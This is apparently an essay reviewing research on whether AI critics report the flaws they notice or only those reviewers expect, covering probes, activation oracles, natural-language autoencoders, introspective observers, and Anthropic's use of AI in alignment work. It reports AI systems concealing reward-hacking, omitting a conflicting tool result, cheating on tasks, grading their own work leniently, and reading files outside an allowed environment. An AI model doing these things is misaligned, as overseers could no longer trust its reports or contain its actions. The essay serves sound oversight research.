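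Exploration also remains difficult, because the search can easily score the closeness of every word but can check the verdict only after finishing a version. As a next step, Pfau suggested taking cases where researchers already know that a model relies on some subtle feature, and checking whether versions that alter this feature score higher than versions that alter something irrelevant.

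## Can looking inside the model show what it left out?

Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method whose feedback depends only on a model's behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. A tester could instead examine the critic's activations, the numbers a language model computes between reading a text and writing an answer.

Suppose a critic complains about the sample size in the probe proposal but doesn't mention the missing full stops. If its activations showed that it had registered them, the tester could rule out that it was unable to detect the flaw. A test with planted flaws needs this separate evidence of detection. However, the critic might still have left the flaw out because it seemed minor.

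*Did you lie?* (2026) sets a similar standard for research on lying by counting a false statement as a lie only if the model believes otherwise. It also warns that a prompt containing part of the answer can change the belief researchers are trying to verify. A tester can read activations without asking the critic anything.

### Four tools for reading activations

A probe is the simplest tool. One common way to build a probe is to subtract the average activation for incorrect examples from the average for correct ones:

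v = ā(correct) − ā(incorrect).

The further a text's activation points in the direction v, the more likely the probe rates the text to be correct. These ratings depend heavily on the examples used to build the probe. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, built probes from pairs of programs that differed only in a bug. On one benchmark, these probes were good at telling the correct program from the buggy one, but this did not transfer to ranking models' ordinary attempts at the same tasks. A probe built from examples with planted flaws might likewise miss flaws that occur naturally.

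An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples of tasks that included predicting nearby text and answering questions about hidden instructions.

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations without being asked a question. One model describes an activation h in words, and a second produces an approximation ĥ from the description alone. Training rewards the first model when ĥ is close to h, meaning that ‖h − ĥ‖² is small. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs that captured 60–80% of the variation in activations.

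A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks each activation into a few features from a large learned dictionary. A person or a model then labels each feature from the texts that activate it most. An SAE may have no feature for a concept that was rare in its training data.

### What the tools have recovered

Researchers often test these tools on models trained to keep a secret. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested their oracle on 20 models that hinted at a secret word but never said it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that read activations or other internals. Another model followed coded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle identified these 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool of this kind. On one of the three kinds of secret they tested, however, a method that only prompted the model outperformed the oracle.

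Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and conceal this. AI auditors with an NLA could discover that the model knew it was exploiting these biases, even without access to its training data. SAEs didn't reliably help. They had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. Explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer also didn't mention reward models.

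NLAs have also exposed an omission that nobody trained into the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a calculation whose answer was 491 and rigged its code tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. When Opus gave its answer, the NLA's description referred to deception and to something being incorrect. Earlier descriptions did not, so the researchers concluded that Opus had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A critic's omission could look similar, but Opus had worked out the correct answer itself, which is much easier than finding a subtle flaw in a paper.

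Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that activations can contain knowledge a model doesn't state when asked. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essayist's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it did better from reading NLA descriptions of its own activations than from reading the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. If a stronger model can find a flaw by reading the proposal, reviewers don't need to search the critic's activations for it.

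The closest evidence we have on AI critics comes from AI judges. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 judges on pairs of answers in which the more attractive answer was worse. The judges' verdicts matched human labels 45.6% of the time, while probes on their activations matched 84.6%. Choosing the shorter answer would have matched 79.9%, but after the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still matched 68.6%. With shuffled labels, the probes matched 50.7%. The judges' activations therefore contained useful information that their verdicts didn't reflect.

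Mukherjee and Sitaram caution that the judges may not have used this information. Probes had no advantage on two tasks where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. The probes were also trained on human labels, so they show that a judge's activations can predict human preferences better than its verdicts do. To expose a human simulator, a probe would have to find something the human labels got wrong.

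### Anthropic's CHIVE study

Even if a tester knows that a critic registered a flaw, they may want to know what made it leave the flaw out. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether activation-reading tools help explain a model's behaviour. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
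2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and selects unexpected behaviours.
3. An AI agent runs 5–15 experiments on each behaviour. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects new answers and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. It wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, but the function returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 answers contained the mistake. The original names had apparently misled Gemma.

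The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. A predictor agent read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some predictors could also use one of the tools up to five times.

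The table shows results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
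| Conversation and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the conversation alone. More tool calls didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings. The results were similar for Qwen3-8B and for a reasoning model.

The tools usually described both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The NLA stated the cause for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation. The NLA also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect, which lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%.

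Some descriptions were misleading. When asked about streaming goals on Twitch without a channel, Gemma used "xqc", copied from a default setting in an unrelated tool. Because xqc is also a famous streamer, the NLA's descriptions mentioned other famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default wouldn't matter.

### Does the result carry over to critics?

Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why these tools might still be useful elsewhere. CHIVE mostly finds simple behaviours, such as coding mistakes, and a model may represent a plan to fool a grader more distinctly than it represents these. Auditors also often want to know what a model believed, rather than what it would have done with a different prompt. They can also focus on unusually specific descriptions instead of relying on the tool every time. But the researchers don't find failure on simple behaviours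 encouraging for harder ones, and they would treat causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the study, a coauthor described a case where the tools seem more promising. A model might give a subtly flawed answer and know about the flaw, while people have no practical way to notice it. This closely resembles a critic that omits a flaw its reviewers can't see. CHIVE doesn't test such cases, because people can check all its claims by editing the prompt.

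The result therefore bears more on why a critic omitted a flaw than on whether it registered one. A tester who wants to know whether the expected readers caused the omission would do better to change the description of the readers and run the critic again. Bazzani and Mossing's results support this. Their improvements to NLAs helped on most tests, but not at telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done without the hint.

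Hidden words and invented biases may also be unusually easy to find in a reading of a model's activations, because they appear nowhere in the prompt. A critic's activations would contain a lot of information about the proposal it had read, so a mention of punctuation might only reflect the punctuation in the proposal's text.

### Training models to report on themselves

The same CHIVE experiments worked better as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model to predict whether an edit would change their own answers. They then tested whether both models could predict the effect of removing a hint, such as a user's opinion. The training data had no examples of this.

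When the hint was a user's opinion about a moral dispute, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time before training. After training, it answered yes in 82% of cases where removing the opinion would have changed its answer and in 9% of cases where it wouldn't. Claude Opus 4.8, given the same conversations, answered yes in 67% and 12% of these cases, respectively. The larger Qwen model also improved, but still answered yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered. On new CHIVE investigations, including some with prompts from a different source, both trained models came close to Opus.

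A developer could ask a critic whether it would have mentioned the full stops if its readers had been specialists, then check the answer by running the critic again. The reward wouldn't depend on the reviewers' opinion, just as it wouldn't if the critic were predicting the result of an untried experiment. But the developer would have to know about the full stops already to ask this. Finding unknown flaws would require open questions, such as "What did you leave out, and why?" Training on open explanations had mixed results. On new investigations, the explanations helped weak models predict behaviour but misled strong ones with confident claims that were often wrong.

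The trained models may also have learned about themselves only as an outsider could. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a different model on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as the trained Qwen did. They found the same when they swapped the two models' roles.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers added an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B and trained it to answer questions about what the assistant would do or had done. For some examples, they secretly told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to infer the trait from the reply. They tested the observer on sycophancy, lies under pressure, cheating on coding tasks and other behaviours absent from its training.

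| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
| Training the assistant to be honest | 0.864 |
| Another model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |

Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers take this as evidence that the observer benefited from sharing the assistant's internal computation. But an outside model without this training scored 0.828, so the two larger models may have been poor monitors. The researchers also didn't train Qwen to observe the other models, which the test by Karvonen and colleagues would require.

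Training the observer also made the assistant more forthcoming. When the researchers asked the assistant directly about its behaviour, the score was 0.892 after retraining, up from 0.776 before. OpenAI wants confessions to have a similar effect, but the observer learns to answer many kinds of question instead of only admitting faults.

A developer could secretly instruct a critic model to omit a particular flaw, then train the observer to report the omission. But the observer might learn to recognise only omissions that follow an instruction. The existing tests used only questions with two possible answers, so they don't show whether an observer could describe an unknown flaw accurately.

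*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that probes of a model's internal belief predicted whether it would take back its own wrong answers. If critics behave similarly, they may be more willing to admit leaving out a flaw when they had clearly registered it. This gives some reason to combine readings of a critic's internals with follow-up questions.

Developers would have to be careful about rewarding a critic when readings of its internals show no sign that it left something out. The introspective oversight researchers advise against using an observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers altered a model's activations until probes detected none of its harmful behaviour, even though the behaviour continued.

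### Whose belief does a reading show?

A critic that writes for reviewers may internally represent both what they will think and what its own analysis finds, though it may not have a single view of its own. If a method for reading the model's internals indicates that the data are sound, it could be detecting either. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, examined a method that searches, without labels, for a pattern that gives opposite values to a statement and its negation. They proved that many features besides knowledge meet this condition. Reviewers' opinions would too, since a reviewer who accepts that the data are sound will usually reject the claim that they aren't. Farquhar and colleagues expected that future unsupervised methods would also struggle to tell a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

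Adding labels brings back the reviewers' mistakes. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the labels for truth probes follow human knowledge, which may differ from what the model has learned. It also notes that a probe with only two outputs will classify an underspecified claim as true or false when it is neither. Many objections to alignment proposals are underspecified.

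A probe that read only the reviewers' opinions would look accurate as long as the reviewers were usually right, so the tester should score it separately on cases where they are wrong.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used a test of this kind. Its models answered correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and made systematic errors when it contained "Bob". The researchers trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, then tested them on hard questions with "Bob", scoring only the cases where Alice's and Bob's answers differed. To a significant extent, the probes' outputs still matched Alice's correct answers rather than Bob's errors. This suggests that developers could train a probe on simple proposals that reviewers understand and use it on harder ones. However, Bob's artificial errors may be easier to separate from the truth than reviewers'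 beliefs are.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that a probe for what people of a past era believed pointed in a direction almost unrelated to that of a probe for truth. This offers some further hope that a critic also represents reviewers' beliefs separately from its own. But the researchers caution that their truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement sounds, rather than whether the model believes it.

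A tool that answers in words can also find a flaw by itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. If it reconstructed enough of the false statements, it could notice the missing full stops even though the critic hadn't. An NLA might be less prone to this, since no question hints at an answer, but it often invents details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims repeated at several points in a text were more likely to be true. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that standard training made NLAs more useful for predicting behaviour but also increased unsupported details. A new training method kept the improvement in usefulness and limited the increase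 in unsupported details.

A flaw that humans have no concept for would be the hardest to read from the model's internals. Nobody could label examples of it to train a probe, and an SAE might have a feature for it that people couldn't interpret. An NLA would have to describe it in existing words, perhaps as a familiar problem with the sample size, or leave it in the 20–40% of variation that its descriptions don't capture. A tester might still notice that an unlabelled feature was active whenever a certain kind of experiment later failed. They could then edit proposals until the feature switched off and run both versions to see what the edit had fixed. Pfau's counterfactual search similarly edits a paper until the verdict changes.

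## How much could such critics mislead automated alignment research?

A critic that misses the same flaws as its reviewers could help convince a developer that a dangerous model is safe, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. The harm depends mainly on how often the critic fails to report flaws that reviewers overlook. It should be greater for conceptual proposals than for those researchers can test by experiment.

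### How honest research could produce a false assurance

In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, AI agents and people study the next model and combine their results into an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of how likely the model is not to be scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own. If the estimate is reassuring enough, the developer deploys the model, which then joins the research on its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming either. They worry that the developer will be confident but wrong, whereas it would know if it had simply failed to find a solution.

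Most sciences correct such mistakes over time. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Alignment researchers can't rely on this, because they might discover the mistake only after deploying a misaligned model. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or models deliberately trained to misbehave, and judge how much the results reveal about the model they care about.

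Some mistakes would be simple ones that reviewers don't look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, and the file name could reveal the test to the model taking it. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not think to check. A human simulator would then leave the problem out of its critique too, even if it had noticed it.

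An assessment can also be wrong when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but share an assumption about how models work. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance of scheming before anyone reads the papers. An honest model would pass the test in every paper, and a scheming model would have a 50% chance of passing each one. If the tests were independent, a scheming model would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so ten passes would leave about a 0.1% chance of scheming.

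Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. Its chance of passing all ten becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/1,024) ≈ 0.101,

and the chance of scheming after ten passes is 0.101 / 1.101, or about 9%. This is roughly 90 times the first estimate. A critic that checked the papers one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them. It would have to question the assumption itself, and if the reviewers all accept that assumption, a human simulator won't.

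Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking an agent to condense a large body of research into a few new pieces of work that are easier for people to check. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the condensed version, and the developer would score the first agent on how accurate those predictions were. That would leave less correlated evidence to combine. But a mistake running through all the original research would probably survive, because the score rewards reproducing the original conclusions.

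### How much is a critic's approval worth?

The same problem arises when a developer combines the opinions of reviewers and a critic. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 alignment proposals have a serious flaw. Reviewers catch 60% of these flaws, and so does the critic. For simplicity, neither ever rejects a sound proposal.

| Who checks the proposals | Flawed proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Share of approved proposals with a serious flaw |
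|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 200 | 500 | 29% |
| Reviewers and an independent critic | 80 | 500 | 14% |
| Reviewers and a critic that misses the same flaws | 200 | 500 | 29% |

The independent critic halves the risk, while approval from the critic with the same blind spots adds nothing. In general,

odds of a flaw after approval = odds before × m × k,

where m is the chance that reviewers miss a flaw, and k is the chance that the critic misses a flaw the reviewers have missed. Here k is 0.4 for the independent critic and 1 for the other.

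The critic's overall success rate doesn't appear in the formula, so it can be misleading. A critic that catches every flaw the reviewers catch and a quarter of the flaws they miss would find 70% of all flaws, but 23% of approved proposals would still be flawed. A critic that found only 50% of flaws, but did so independently of the reviewers, would lower that share to 17%.

Asking more critics doesn't help if they all have the same blind spots. A developer who consulted five such critics and treated their opinions as independent would estimate the risk at about 0.4% when it was still 29%. Copies of one model share weights and training data, which Bowkis and colleagues list among the sources of correlated error. Kim and colleagues compared AI criticisms of scientific papers and found that different models overlap too.

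Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could help estimate k. One team would prompt an agent to hide errors in research papers, and another team would look for them with AI assistance. If the researchers also recorded which errors people missed when working alone, they could see how many of those the AI had found.

### What a human simulator still contributes

The illustration assumes that reviewers always work at their best. If they were tired and caught only 30% of the flaws, they would approve 350 flawed proposals, and 41% of approved proposals would be flawed. A critic that predicted what the same people would notice when rested would bring that share back down to 29%, because it would consistently find the flaws they can find at their best, though no others.

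A critic that dealt with routine flaws would leave human reviewers more time for subtle ones. Developers need that help. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude was producing so much code.

The benefit of such a critic depends on whose judgement it has learned. If hurried reviewers supplied its training ratings, it may only reproduce a hurried review. Reviewers would also have to keep looking for subtle flaws themselves, but they may stop if they believe the critic has already done so.

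### Is a good proposal easier to recognise than to write?

In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed building an AI just good enough at alignment research to help align its successors. He found it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with a good one, so he thought people could pick out the best of a hundred or a million ideas from a model. He also pointed out that if people can't recognise good proposals, they will struggle to adopt the ones that humans write.

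In the comments on the forum version, one reader objected that optimizing for proposals that look good to reviewers also rewards proposals that fool them. Another put invented numbers on this. Among all texts of 10,000 bits, perhaps 2²⁰⁰ look like promising alignment proposals and 2¹⁰⁰ of those would actually work. A promising proposal chosen at random would then work with probability

2¹⁰⁰ / 2²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

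Choosing the proposals that look best wouldn't help, since all of them already look good. Longer study would rule out many bad proposals, but according to this argument, an enormous number would remain.

This calculation is weak because neither people nor models write proposals by picking texts at random. A defender of Leike's view replied that, by the same argument, almost everything people write to look like good alignment work would be persuasive but wrong. The objector answered that people can examine their own thinking and explain it to colleagues, who can then judge the process as well as the result. An AI's thinking may be so different that a fake explanation would be easier for it to produce than a real one that people could follow.

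Leike's defender agreed that people are easier to fool when they evaluate a proposal quickly, but argued that doing good work should soon become the easier way to win approval in a long evaluation where equally well-informed critics point out holes. This assumes that the critics mention the holes they find. If they mention only those that the evaluators expect, a longer evaluation may not make it much harder to pass off a bad proposal as a good one.

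Leike then distinguished a strong and a weak version of his claim. The strong version is that people can tell good proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. If so, RLHF should be enough to train the first useful AI alignment researcher. He thought the strong version was probably false, though it might hold for the earliest such systems. He was generally optimistic about the weak version, which is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them.

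Human-simulator failure mostly threatens the weak version. An assistant that reports only the flaws reviewers already expect barely improves the judgement of careful reviewers, so the developer would still need the strong version to be true.

Leike's defender also argued that people can recognise a good cipher, or an attack on one, more easily than they can invent it. Another commenter answered that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning what makes a cipher secure. The point about attacks is still a good reason to want an AI critic, since a reviewer who would never have thought of the problem in Pfau's transformer paper could confirm it by running the code, but only if the critic mentioned it.

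In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on the same question, Leike maintained that evaluation is easier than generation in academic research, including alignment research. He acknowledged exceptions such as signatures, which are easier to write than to authenticate. His defender in the comments was less sure about alignment research as a whole, placing it somewhere between mathematics, where checking is much easier than discovery, and fields that depend on complicated judgements.

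### Empirical and conceptual proposals

Carlsmith similarly distinguishes empirical from conceptual alignment research. Empirical work resembles ordinary science, because researchers can test a claim with further experiments. Conceptual work includes threat models, overall strategies and criticism of approaches that nobody can test yet. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing, and they have a much weaker record in fields that work this way, such as philosophy and futurism.

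A critic's omission is easier to recover from in empirical work. If the critic doesn't mention the missing full stops in the probe proposal, another team may still find that the probe fails on new statements. But if it omits a flaw in a conceptual argument, the developer may act on the argument before anything exposes the flaw.

Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first and using it to improve the evaluation of everything else. Agents could run huge numbers of experiments on scalable oversight, interpretability, and how models behave outside the situations they were trained for. They could also run experiments on critics. The test that varies the stated readers can need hundreds of proposals, which is a lot of work for a human team but much less for many agents.

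He also expects companies to work on the evaluation problem for commercial reasons, because they want to automate other work that is hard to judge, such as biology and business strategy. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an AI that matches the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that could be assessed only through argument. Developers would still have to combine many kinds of evidence into an estimate of the risk.

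Bowkis and colleagues think this last step could go badly wrong. They add that even experiments that seem clear-cut involve judgement calls, such as which behaviours to look for and how to present the results. An agent trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests will learn only as much about honesty as those tests measure.

Automated experiments could show that a critic reports 95% of planted flaws, but people would still have to judge whether it would also report flaws that nobody could have planted. Carlsmith's approach is nevertheless worthwhile, because developers would know much more about where critics fail before relying on one for a conceptual question.

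### How much alignment research does AI already do and review?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives figures on AI's role in the company's own research. According to a Chinese news report on the figures, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. The figures cover AI research in general, not just alignment, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each task was.

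People directly check only a small part of what the agents do. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, go to a human reviewer. The monitors look for dangerous actions, not flawed research, but people will probably never see a problem that the monitors rank as unimportant.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Judging a conceptual alignment proposal is not a well-specified task, so the ability to evaluate such proposals may not be improving as quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses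 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which limits what outsiders can check.

Claude also does alignment research. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 methods and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the safety tests. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

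To check the agents' conduct across the wider project, Anthropic had Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 of their transcripts, and it found attempts to cheat in 39. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that this monitor had caught most of the cheating, because Opus's attempts still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but warned that this might not be true of future models. Its announcement gave no measured rate of missed cases, which researchers could have estimated by planting cheating that people would be unlikely to spot.

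Anthropic also uses Claude to review its own safety assessments, which is much closer to asking a critic about an alignment proposal. An earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, reviewed the alignment assessment for the September 2026 release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). The reviewer could read many of the company's internal Slack channels. Anthropic called the review an experimental source of additional assurance about whether the assessment was accurate and complete. A June 2026 system card included a similar review.

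Access to Slack should help the reviewing model notice when an assessment omits something that employees know. But it also shows the model what employees already believe, which is the information a human simulator would use. A review that closely matches the staff's concerns could therefore come from a human simulator or from a critic that reports its own judgment.

Some of Anthropic's tests give indirect evidence about whether such a review is candid. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, the first model to do so since Claude Opus 4.7. It was also more willing than recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert something it knew to be false, if it thought doing so would cause little harm. Both results are for Mythos 5.1, but the review was written by Mythos 5. The system card's section on honesty also covers factual errors and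 the copying of leaked answers, but none of these tests measures whether a model reviewing an assessment reports every serious problem it notices.

Anthropic acknowledges that its internal evaluations have missed things. Outside evaluators discovered several recent incidents that these evaluations did not, including one in which Fable 5.1 read files outside the environment it was supposed to stay in. Anthropic could test its reviewing model directly by removing an important finding from a draft assessment and not mentioning the removal in Slack. The model would need access to the original evidence, and the testers would have to choose a finding whose absence most of their colleagues wouldn't notice.
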